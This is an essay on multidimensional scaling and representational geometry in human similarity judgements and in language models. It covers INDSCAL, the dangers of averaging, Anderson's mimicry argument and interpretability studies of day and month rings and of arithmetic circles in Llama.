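This comparison needs at least three tables, because two people will always appear to share a set of axes, whether or not a third would fit them. Any linear distortion of a map amounts to stretching it along perpendicular directions and then rotating it, so we can take the first person's map as the standard and use the directions in which the second person's map stretches as the axes. In de Leeuw's other example, which has two tables of judgements about rectangles, the two methods therefore reach exactly the same stress, 0.055.

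The red-green axis also appears when the stimuli do not differ in wavelength. Some flickering black-and-white patterns, like those on a spinning Benham's disk, look faintly coloured. In *Multidimensional scaling of subjective colors by color-blind observers* (1977), six people with normal vision judged the similarity of these colours, and their map resembled the usual hue circle. The map of five people with red-green deficiencies was compressed along the red-green axis. The study suggests that colour-blindness may involve the central nervous system as well as the pigments in the eye.

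People with normal colour vision also differ in their weights, though much less. Bonnardel, Beniwal and colleagues (2015), in *Perceptual color spacing derived from Maximum Likelihood Multidimensional Scaling*, showed 77 design students in India two sets of 21 hues, one vivid and one pale. For each set, the students picked the odd one out in 70 groups of three. A shared component accounted for 56 percent of the variance in their choices for the vivid set and 65 percent for the pale set, while the next component accounted for only 4 and 2 percent. Yet the ratio of each student's red-green weight to their blue-yellow weight correlated at 0.49 between the two sets, so it was a small but real characteristic of the student. Bonnardel and colleagues also cite earlier work in which women who carry a gene for colour deficiency showed a mild version of the same compression. Variation with a person's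 genes is much stronger evidence that an axis is part of the visual system than a correlation with a rating.

INDSCAL can still miss some differences between observers. Helm found that colour-deficient observers needed more than two dimensions, apparently because they underestimated large distances, especially between reds and greens. This could be an instance of the horseshoe effect. Some colour-deficient people also make distinctions that others do not. Bosten, Robinson and colleagues (2005), in *Multidimensional scaling reveals a color dimension unique to 'color-deficient' observers*, found an extra dimension in men with deuteranomaly, a condition that affects about 6 percent of men and shifts the sensitivity of one type of cone. A shared map can include this dimension if everyone else has a weight of zero on it, but a map built only from the judgements of people with normal vision would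 not reveal it.

### Models in place of people

Different language models could take the place of people in INDSCAL, as could different layers, prompts or training checkpoints of one model. Each would supply a table of distances between the same items, and INDSCAL would search for axes that are stretched more in some tables than in others. No published study seems to do this. Most comparisons between models use scores such as CKA, which rotation does not affect, so they can show that two models arrange items similarly but not which axes they share.

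The human studies suggest using at least three tables of distances, because two will always yield shared axes. The tables must also differ in how much they stretch one axis relative to another. If all distances grew by the same factor from layer to layer, the axes would stay arbitrary. Stretching the shared axes should also fit the tables nearly as well as distorting the map freely for each one. Varying the prompt seems the most promising way to produce the tables, because a researcher can predict what each prompt should do. Asking about the taste of fruits ought to stretch a different axis from asking about their colour, just as colour-blindness ought to shrink the red-green axis.

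### What averaging can create

Without such a method, researchers often average ratings across subjects. Ashby, Maddox and Lee (1994), in *On the Dangers of Averaging Across Subjects When Using Multidimensional Scaling*, warned that this changes the structure of the data. Averaged similarity ratings are likely to fit a standard MDS model well even if the model fits no individual subject's ratings. They suspected that this happens because averaging itself makes the ratings more symmetric.

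Three people judging three items are enough to show the problem:

| | A to B | B to C | A to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Person 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Person 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Average | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

Each person violates the triangle inequality, so no map fits any of them. The average fits an equilateral triangle perfectly.

Averaging can also change which distance formula fits best. *Avoiding the dangers of averaging across subjects when using multidimensional scaling* describes a simulation by Ashby and colleagues in which noisy data generated with one metric could, after averaging, fit another metric better. Differences in attention could have a similar effect. Suppose two shapes differ by 3 units in width and 4 in height. If half the people notice only width and the other half only height, the average judgement is 3.5, which is half the city-block distance of 3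 + 4 = 7. The average is half the city-block distance for every other pair too, so the group seems to add the two differences although no individual does.

Studies of activations often average over prompts, for instance to get one vector for each month. This differs from averaging judgements because the researcher averages the points themselves and computes the distances afterwards. It reduces the influence of the other words in a prompt, but it can also create a shape that appears in no single prompt. Suppose that in half the prompts a model separates the months only by how wintry they are, so that they lie along a line from January to July. In the other half it separates them only by spring against autumn, along a second line at right angles to the first. If θ is a month's angle around the year, its average activation is

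½(cos θ, 0) + ½(0, sin θ) = ½(cos θ, sin θ)

The months' average activations across prompts form a perfect circle, but no prompt places all twelve in a ring. In the first kind of prompt, for example, March and November have identical activations. The pitch helix could also be an artefact of averaging.

To check for this, a researcher can run each prompt with all twelve months, changing nothing else, then plot each prompt's twelve activations separately and see whether they already form a ring. A single prompt will be noisy, so it also helps to measure how much the distance between March and November varies across prompts. In the example, the distance is 0 in half the prompts and 1.73 in the other half. If the ring were present in every prompt, the two months would be apart in all of them.

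### Similar in what respect?

Judgements may also depend on which other items are present. Tversky argued that features count for more when they help to divide the items at hand into groups, which he called the diagnosticity principle. He asked people which of three countries was most similar to Austria, and changed only one of the three:

| Set 1 | Share | Set 2 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 49% | Sweden | 14% |
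| Hungary | 36% | Hungary | 60% |
| Poland | 15% | Norway | 26% |

In the first set, which includes Poland, the obvious division in 1977 was between communist and non-communist countries, which puts Austria with Sweden. In the second, which includes Norway, it was between Scandinavia and central Europe, which puts Austria with Hungary. If the presence of Poland or Norway really changes how similar Austria is to Sweden, no single map can be right for both sets.

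Substitution is a simpler explanation. Suppose 49 percent of people would choose a Scandinavian country and 51 percent an eastern European one, whichever countries are available. In the second set, Sweden and Norway split the 49 percent, while Hungary gets all 51 percent. Hungary's share would therefore rise by 15 points even if nobody changed their mind about any pair of countries. The actual rise was 24 points, so substitution could account for more than half of it.

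In *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, Evers and Lakens (2014) ran two preregistered replications and found an average effect of 4.75 percent, in line with Tversky's result. Once they ruled out substitution, the remaining effect was 0.41 percent and not statistically significant. This is reassuring for anyone who builds maps from odd-one-out choices, since those methods assume that the third item does not change the similarity of the other two.

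The question people are answering matters more than the alternatives. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in 1972 that calling two things similar tells us almost nothing unless we specify how they are similar, because any two things have countless properties in common. *Multidimensional scaling analyses of two construction-related tasks* (Whang, Crowe and Georgopoulos, 1999) compared two tasks that used the same fragments of a square. Judgements of similarity depended more on whether a fragment enclosed a space, while judgements of how well fragments fitted together depended more on symmetry. For Corter and Tversky's cartoon faces, head shape mattered more when people gave ratings, and expression mattered more when they learned names.

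Goodman's objection is less damaging if the respects are limited in number and act like INDSCAL's weights. People could then use one map and stretch its axes to suit each question. If the items were arranged differently for each question, a map made for one question would be of little use for another.

### Do concepts keep their places in context?

In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) examined this in 23 language models from six families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They put each of about 1,000 words into a neutral prompt ("Thinking of the following concept") and into five others that directed attention to the word's category, sensory properties, typical situations, feelings or general knowledge. They calculated each word's displacements by subtracting its activation in the neutral prompt from its activation in each of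 the other prompts.

A context moved different words in different ways, so no single direction described all the displacements. The first principal component explained only 7 to 15 percent of their variance. The differences between words were partly systematic. Words with many close neighbours in meaning tended to move less (correlations of −0.22 to −0.32 in the four models reported in detail), and the displacements of concrete words tended to lie closer to the average direction (−0.21 to −0.41). Even the strongest of these correlations leaves most of the variation unexplained.

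Stretching alone could displace words in varied directions, because stretching an axis moves the words at its two ends in opposite directions. But if a context stretched only one axis, nearly all the variance in the displacements would fall on one component. The first component holds at most 15 percent of the variance, so a context would have to stretch at least seven axes. To test whether stretching is all that happens, one could check whether the same linear rule predicts every word's displacement from its starting position.

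Agreement was much higher between models than between words. In most pairs of models, CKA stayed above 0.7 at matching depths, except for a drop near the last layers. This held for relations between words in the same prompt and between different uses of one word in Wikipedia sentences. Scrambling the words of the prompts substantially reduced the agreement, so it does not come only from the words being the same.

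Hu and colleagues also used how a context moved words in one model to predict how it would move a word in another. To predict the displacement of "apple" in Llama, for example, they would find the words that moved in a similar direction to "apple" in Qwen, then average those words' displacements in Llama, weighting each word by how similar its direction was in Qwen. For words held out of the averaging, these predictions were consistently better than those made with shuffled weights, which did no better than chance.

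They conclude that concepts are stable because the relations between them remain consistent, and flexible because context moves each one differently. But the evidence for stability is mostly agreement between models. The arrangement of words could change completely between prompts, and two models would still have a CKA of 1 if it changed the same way in both. Showing that a concept keeps its place would require comparing the tables for the neutral and sensory prompts within a single model.

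### New instances

A geometry recovered from some members of a concept should also hold for the other members. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) includes this test in a benchmark that covers six concepts (animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years) and four models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

For each instance, such as "lion", GPT-5 wrote 100 sentences ending in that word, and the researchers recorded the activation just before it. They withheld either whole categories, such as all mammals, or scattered instances, and used the rest to find a geometry. Most of the methods gave a flat subspace of 1 to 16 dimensions centred on the average activation. The researchers then steered the model by mixing random points from the geometry into its activations while it answered unrelated questions. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 2 on whether they mentioned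 the concept, were fluent and followed the instruction. A fourth score measured how varied the instances were, and the final score was the harmonic mean of the four.

| Method (Gemma 3 1B) | Score |
|---|---|
| Five kinds of flat subspace | 1.54–1.59 |
| Random directions around the same centre | 1.39 |
| Single direction (difference in means) | 1.04 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.99 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.98 |

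In one model, five ways of choosing the axes gave almost the same result, and random directions did only slightly worse. The position of the centre seems to matter more in this model than the directions around it. Random directions did substantially worse in the other three models, and prompting did better than every steering method in the larger ones.

MAXBENCH cannot show whether a method has found the right axes within its subspace. The researchers draw points from a cloud that is equally wide in every direction, so rotating the axes within the subspace changes nothing. MDS maps have the same limitation.

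With the flat subspaces, Gemma 3 1B mentioned 60 to 72 animals and 26 to 36 countries that were not in the data used to find the geometry. But a single direction also produced 41 unseen animals, and a line can hardly contain a separate place for each of them. Pushing the activations towards animals in general may be enough to produce unseen ones, since the model can already name many animals.

Days allow a more specific test, because a missing day should have a definite place on the ring. Appapogu and colleagues drew a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the days, then repeated this with some days left out:

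| | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve through all days | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| Curve with days missing | 1.84 | 1.69 | 1.64 |
| Flat subspaces | 1.76–1.84 | 1.75–1.81 | 1.70–1.72 |

The full curve did best in Gemma, but the second row is the fairer comparison because the flat subspaces also lacked some of the days. In that row, the curve matches the best flat subspace in one model and does worse than every flat subspace in the other two.

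The small drop when days are missing is weak evidence that the curve passes through the right places. A curve that never produced two of the seven days would still score about 1.90 out of 2 if it was otherwise perfect and seven equally common days earn the maximum for variety. A more informative test would be to leave out Wednesday, take the point on the curve halfway between Tuesday and Thursday, and count how often the model writes "Wednesday".

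## Does the geometry affect behaviour?

A map can stay the same across people and contexts without affecting how anyone arrives at an answer. Psychologists could test for this effect only by using the map to predict new behaviour. With a language model, researchers can also change an activation and check whether the output changes as the geometry predicts.

Psychologists made fairly modest claims for their maps. In 1970 Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman gave the name "second-order isomorphism" to the idea that relations among representations mirror relations among things, even if no single representation resembles its object. A mental representation of a square need not be square, but it should be more like the representation of a rectangle than that of a star, because a square is more like a rectangle than a star. In their experiment, people judged how similar the shapes of 15 American states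 were, once from the names and once from outlines, and the two sets of judgements had much the same structure.

Representational similarity analysis and CKA compare tables of relations in the same way. Agreement between two such tables does not show how a person or a model uses the representations.

### One behaviour, two explanations

In the 1970s psychologists disagreed about whether people store mental images as something like pictures or as lists of abstract statements, which they called propositions. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour could not show which view was right. An experiment always tests a representation together with the processes that work on it, and two different representations can produce the same behaviour if their processes differ in a way that compensates.

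The proof is short. Let E be the process that encodes a stimulus, T a process that transforms the resulting representation, and D the process that turns it into a response. Now take a different kind of representation, and a function f that translates each old representation into its own new one, so that f⁻¹ can translate it back. Define new processes:

E* = fE, T* = fTf⁻¹, D* = Df⁻¹

Applying them in order gives D*T*E* = Df⁻¹fTf⁻¹fE = DTE. Each f⁻¹ cancels the f beside it, so every stimulus leads to the same response as before.

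For example, two systems could find the day three days after Friday in different ways. One could place the days on a circle and move three sevenths of the way around from Friday. The other could number the days from Monday as 1 to 7, add 3 to 5, and subtract 7 because the result is above 7. Both answer "Monday", and they agree on every other question of this kind, so their answers alone can't show which uses a circle.

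Anderson's example was an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Shepard in which people decided whether a tilted letter was normal or mirror-reversed. People take longer the further the letter is from upright, as if they were turning a picture in their minds. In the picture-like model, the letter is a grid of filled and empty squares, which the person rotates in small steps. In the propositional model, the letter is a list of lines with their lengths and angles, plus one angle for the orientation of the whole letter. The person changes that angle in small steps, which also takes longer for a more tilted letter.

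The proof shows that a mimic exists, but not that it is a sensible one. In the worst case, the mimic must translate each representation back into its original form, run the original process, and translate the result again, so its response times match only if the translations take almost no time. Anderson accepted that such a model could be rejected as too complex, though in actual examples a simpler version had always turned up. He also accepted that physiological data could settle the question, but thought such data unlikely to arrive. The closest equivalent for a language model is its activations, which researchers can both read and change.

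### From confusions to categories

Anderson advised researchers to worry less about finding the one true representation and to build complete models that could turn out to be wrong. Robert Nosofsky did this in 1986 with two people, who each saw more than 12,000 stimulus presentations. He derived a map from their confusions between stimuli and used it to predict how they would sort the same stimuli into categories. The predictions worked only if he assumed that both people had added some unlabelled test items to their memory of the categories.

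In *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, Nosofsky (1989) removed this assumption and tested larger groups. The stimuli were 16 semicircles, each with a line drawn from the centre, combining four sizes with four line angles. One group of students saw each semicircle for 150 milliseconds and had to identify its size and angle. A two-dimensional map fitted to their responses accounted for 97 percent of the variance.

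Four other groups learned to sort the semicircles into two categories. One task divided them by size and another by angle. In the criss-cross task, small semicircles with high angles and large ones with low angles formed one category. In the diagonal task, a slanting line across the grid separated the categories.

The model was a version of the theory that Sanders and colleagues later applied to rocks. It assumes that people categorise an item by its total similarity to the remembered members of each category. The positions on the map stayed fixed, and the model fitted the 16 response rates in each task by adjusting only three numbers: how fast similarity falls with distance, a bias towards one category, and an attention weight, which stretches one axis and shrinks the other as in INDSCAL.

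| Task | Attention to angle | Variance explained | Variance explained with equal attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.10 | 99.4% | 97.0% |
| Angle | 0.98 | 99.6% | 86.4% |
| Criss-cross | 0.80 | 95.2% | 83.1% |
| Diagonal | 0.81 | 98.4% | 85.0% |

One semicircle in the angle task shows the effect of the attention weight. It had a fairly low angle, like the members of category 1, but lay close to a member of category 2 on the map. With equal attention, the model predicted that people would put it in category 1 only 18 percent of the time. With attention on angle, the prediction rose to 56 percent, close to the observed rate of 57 percent.

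This is strong evidence that similarity, adjusted for attention, can predict behaviour in a new task. It is weaker evidence for the value of scaling, because the map was close to a regular grid of sizes and angles, so the physical measurements might have predicted the categories almost as well. Nosofsky also left out 96 of the 252 students in the sorting tasks because they performed poorly.

The success of the model doesn't establish that people compare stimuli with remembered examples, either. In a rival theory, people's impressions are noisy, and they divide the space into regions and respond according to the region in which an impression falls. Nosofsky showed that the two theories can have exactly the same boundary between categories. If c is the sensitivity, w the attention to an axis and σ² the variance of the noise along it, the boundaries coincide when

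cw = 1/(2σ²)

More attention to angle in one theory is equivalent to less noise along the angle axis in the other. The theories turn a boundary into response rates differently, so their predictions are not identical. But the example is close to what Anderson described, with one map and two accounts of how people use it.

### Replacing one day with another

Shepard manipulated the sounds in his endless scale and had to infer the effect on the listener's representation. In a language model, researchers can manipulate the representation itself, which gives them better evidence about whether the geometry affects behaviour than a correlation between the geometry and a probe's accuracy.

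In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped sparse-autoencoder features that point in similar directions. Some groups formed rings, including those for days, months and years in GPT-2 and for days and months in Mistral 7B. They then gave three models all 49 questions of the form "Two days from Monday is" and all 144 of the form "Four months from January is".

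| Model | Days correct, out of 49 | Months correct, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has both rings but does no better than guessing, which would give about 7 and 12 correct answers. A model can therefore have a ring without being able to calculate with it.

Engels and colleagues took the activation at the word for the day or month in Mistral and Llama, reduced it to five principal components, and trained a linear probe to place the items around a circle. They moved the activation to the point on the circle for a different day or month and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about that different day or month. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, by which point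 the models had copied the information to the last word of the prompt.

Fitting a circle to seven days in five dimensions is easy, and a probe could come close even if the days were in the wrong order. A further experiment mostly answers this objection. It used a plane in Mistral's layer 8 that the feature groups had already identified, and a linear probe cannot rearrange the days within a plane. Moving points in that plane put the new answer ahead of the old one by 2.01 on the model's internal scoring scale, compared with 2.58 for the original probe. The plane worked better than the probe in neighbouring layers. At layer 6 its lead was 2.32, while the probe trained on layer 8 had almost no effect.

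Engels and colleagues also tried points inside and outside the ring, where no real day lies. Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle. Phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" fell on the Sunday and Tuesday sides of Monday, respectively.

These experiments show that the models can read the day from the ring. Engels and colleagues also call the rings the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks, but the interventions do not establish this. A model that converted the day's position on the ring to a number and then did ordinary addition would respond to the interventions in the same way. Averaging away everything else shows that the ring is sufficient, but not that the model relies on it when other information is present.

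### Steering along the curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues compared the shape of a model's activations with the shape of its outputs. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?", whose answers were days, months, letters or ages. They averaged the activations at layer 28 over all questions with the same answer, reduced them to 64 principal components, and drew a smooth curve through the averages.

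They made a second curve from the probabilities that the model gave to each possible answer. When the answer is Friday, for example, most of the probability goes to "Friday" and much of the rest to "Thursday" and "Saturday". For two sets of probabilities p and q, they used the Hellinger distance:

d = √( ½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² )

The output curve and the activation curve were both loops for days and months, and both open lines for letters and ages. Wurgaft and colleagues then measured the distance along each curve between every pair of answers.

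| | Days | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with distance along the output curve: | | | | |
| distance along the activation curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| straight-line distance between activations | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Departure from normal outputs: | | | | |
| steering along the curve | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| steering in a straight line | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |

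The correlations of 0.999 are less impressive than they look. Distances along an open curve add up, so any two curves that pass through the same items in the same order will have similar distances. If two curves passed through 26 letters in order, and the length of every step on each curve were chosen independently at random between 0.5 and 1.5 times the average, the distances along the two curves would still correlate at about 0.99.

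The low correlations for straight lines are more informative. On a regular flat ring, the correlation between straight-line distance and distance along the ring would be 0.99 for seven days and 0.97 for twelve months. The model's figures of 0.89 and 0.53 suggest that its rings extend well beyond a plane, at least at this layer.

To test whether the geometry affects behaviour, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the activation with each of 50 points in turn along a path from one answer to another. When the path from Monday to Thursday followed the curve, the most likely answer changed from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. When the path was straight, the most likely answer jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle, unrelated words were sometimes more likely than any day.

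The hole in the ring is not a sufficient explanation for the jump. On a flat ring, a straight line from Monday to Thursday passes inside the ring, but it still points towards Tuesday and then Wednesday on the way. The extra dimensions matter more. Take the made-up closed week again, in which only neighbouring days have any similarity (0.5), and suppose that a model answers with the day whose vector has the largest dot product with the activation:

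| Position on the straight line | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | **1** | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A quarter of the way | **0.75** | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Halfway | **0.5** | 0.25 | 0.25 | **0.5** |
| Three quarters | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 | **0.75** |
| End | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | **1** |

As the mixture shifts from Monday to Thursday, the top answer is Monday until halfway and Thursday from then on, never Tuesday or Wednesday. In the full space, the mixture is not much like Tuesday or Wednesday, although a plot of the first two components would put it nearest to them.

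The orderly answers along the curve are partly a result of how the researchers built it. They knew the order of the days and drew the curve through each day's average activation. A path that passes through Tuesday's average should make the model answer "Tuesday", whatever its shape between the averages. A stricter comparison would join the same averages with short straight lines. If that worked equally well, the orderly answers would depend on the order of the averages rather than on the curvature.

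The reverse test is less open to this objection. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that produce those outputs, without requiring them to lie on the activation curve. The paths they found matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.77 for days, 0.75 for months, 0.78 for letters and 0.47 for ages. For straight lines, R² was between 0.23 and 0.42. They limited the search to 32 of the components in which they had fitted the curve, which makes a match easier, but the search could also have found straight lines there.

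Layer 28 is also near the end of a 32-layer model. Little computation remains after it, so similar activations should lead to similar outputs. The experiment shows that the curve matters for producing the answer, but not that the model uses it to work out the answer. Averaging also hides how much the activations for one answer differ between questions.

All four tasks have a known order and one-word answers. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that traits such as sycophancy may not have such a simple geometry, and that they have not steered the intermediate quantities in a calculation.

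### Grids, cars and beliefs

Rings of days and months may come from word statistics, so a structure that the model could not have learned in training is a useful test. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words to the points of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a long list of words produced by wandering between neighbouring points. Distances along the surface fitted to the activations correlated at 0.99 with distances along the output surface, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distances. Steering along one direction of the grid changed the predicted column but barely changed the row, and steering along the other direction did the reverse.

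They also trained a small video model to predict the next frame of a car moving in a valley. The correlations were 0.99 along the curve and 0.06 along a straight line, but some agreement was inevitable because they computed the "output" probabilities from the distances between activations. The frames are better evidence. The car moved smoothly up the hill when the activations followed the curve, but blurred and then jumped when they followed a straight line.

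In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a continuous quantity by giving Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers between 0 and 999, drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. Its activations lay on one smooth curve when the mean varied and on another when the standard deviation varied.

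The curve for the mean is too bent for one direction to describe all of it. A probe that separated a mean of 300 from a mean of 350 became less accurate as Sarfati and colleagues applied it further along the curve. They also steered last-layer activations in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards a mean of 700, aiming for a mean of 500 with the standard deviation still at 100. The mean reached 500, but the standard deviation became much too large. Steering along the curve kept the outputs much closer to the target.

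A wide spread can be correct, though. If someone thinks the mean is equally likely to be 300 or 700, the right prediction has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of about 224. Llama's own predictions also widened when the mean of the numbers in the list suddenly switched from 300 to 700. Its predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the spread took about 300 more tokens to settle. The curve of constant spread is therefore the right path for changing the mean alone, but the model itself doesn't follow it when the evidence changes.

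### Adding months in base ten

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a ring need not be the mechanism. It studies Llama 3.1 8B, the same model that Wurgaft and colleagues steered, and the two teams overlap. When asked a question like "What month is six months after August?", the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, instead of turning August by half a circle.

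They first looked for where the model combines the two inputs. For each layer, they searched for a small set of directions that carried one piece of information, such as the starting month, and swapped that part of the activation between prompts. Just before the block of neurons in layer 18, swapping the starting item changed the answer as expected more than 95 percent of the time. Just after that block, the success rate for months fell by about 80 percentage points, and it became possible to swap the answer itself. Days, hours and ordinary sums such as "6+8=" showed the same pattern.

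At the last word of the prompt, where this happens, Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a ring for the answer until layers 22 to 25. This is weak evidence on its own, because they searched only the first five principal components, and a ring could exist in others.

Moving activations between tasks gave a clearer result. Transferring the relevant part of the activation from the August question into an ordinary sum made the model answer 14, not 2. The model also distinguished 9 from 21, which a ring with twelve positions cannot do because both lead to September. It gave the expected sum in more than 60 percent of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. Transfers in the other direction also worked. The activation from "6+8=" made the model answer "February" to a question about months.

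The model's mistakes fit this account. Most came from questions that pass the end of the cycle, such as two months after December. On a ring, December to February is like any other two-month step, but a model that adds first has to convert the sum, 14, back to a month. For questions the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the transfer still produced the correct sum 63 percent of the time, so the model had often added correctly and failed at the conversion.

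Geometry still plays a part in the addition, but the circles are different. Feucht and colleagues found that the model represents the sum on several circles at once, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, but not 7 or 12. On the circle of period 5, each unit is a turn of 72 degrees, so 6 and 8 add up to 1,008 degrees, which is 288 degrees after complete turns are removed. The numbers 4, 9, 14 and so on all share that position. The position on the circle of period 2 shows that the sum is even, and the circles with longer periods distinguish 14 from 4 and 24.

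Most of this computation depends on only 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of those in layer 18. Turning them off cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 percent, while turning off all the other neurons in the layer cut it only to 86 percent. Each of the 28 neurons belongs to one of the circles, and together the neurons for a circle push the activation towards the right position on it. Moving the activation to a different position on these circles also changed the model's answers about months, days and hours. But Feucht and colleagues had to make the circles ten times their normal size to change these answers, so other parts of the activation probably also affect them.

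These results are compatible with the earlier interventions. Engels and colleagues changed the ring at the word for the starting month, before the addition, and Wurgaft and colleagues intervened at layer 28, after the ring for the answer had formed. In Llama 3.1 8B, the ring seems to hold the question's month and later the answer's month, with ordinary addition in between. Mistral may work differently, and so may Llama on questions about earlier months or the gap between two months, which Feucht and colleagues did not test. They also did not work out how the model turns 14 into February.

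The earlier example of Anderson's argument compared two systems, one that turns a circle and one that adds numbers. A full set of correct answers could not distinguish them, but an activation that produces "14" in a different task can.

### The same function with a different geometry

Anderson's proof has an almost exact counterpart in neural networks. Multiplying a linear network's hidden activations by an invertible matrix can change the distances between them, but the output stays the same if the next layer undoes the multiplication. The matrix corresponds to Anderson's f. The same is true of a language model's final activations and output vectors. Two networks can also have identical hidden geometry but compute different things because their next layers differ.

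Lukas Braun, Erin Grant and Andrew Saxe analysed this freedom in 2025, mainly in two-layer linear networks. They found that requiring good performance on new data or resistance to noisy inputs doesn't remove it, but requiring resistance to noise in the weights limits it. A network with one weight in each of its two layers suggests why. If both weights are 1, an input of 1 gives an output of 1, and an error of 0.1 in each weight changes the output to 1.21. If the weights are 0.01 and 100, the output is also 1, but the same errors change it to about 11. A network that has to tolerate such errors can't use extreme scales, so its geometry is more closely tied to its task.

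Andrew Lampinen and colleagues point out that a network can compute an easy property and a hard one equally well, yet the easy one may account for much more of the variance in its activations. PCA and similarity tables will then mostly reflect the easy property. A researcher who looked only at the leading components of Llama's activations could likewise find the ring of months and miss the circles the model uses to add.
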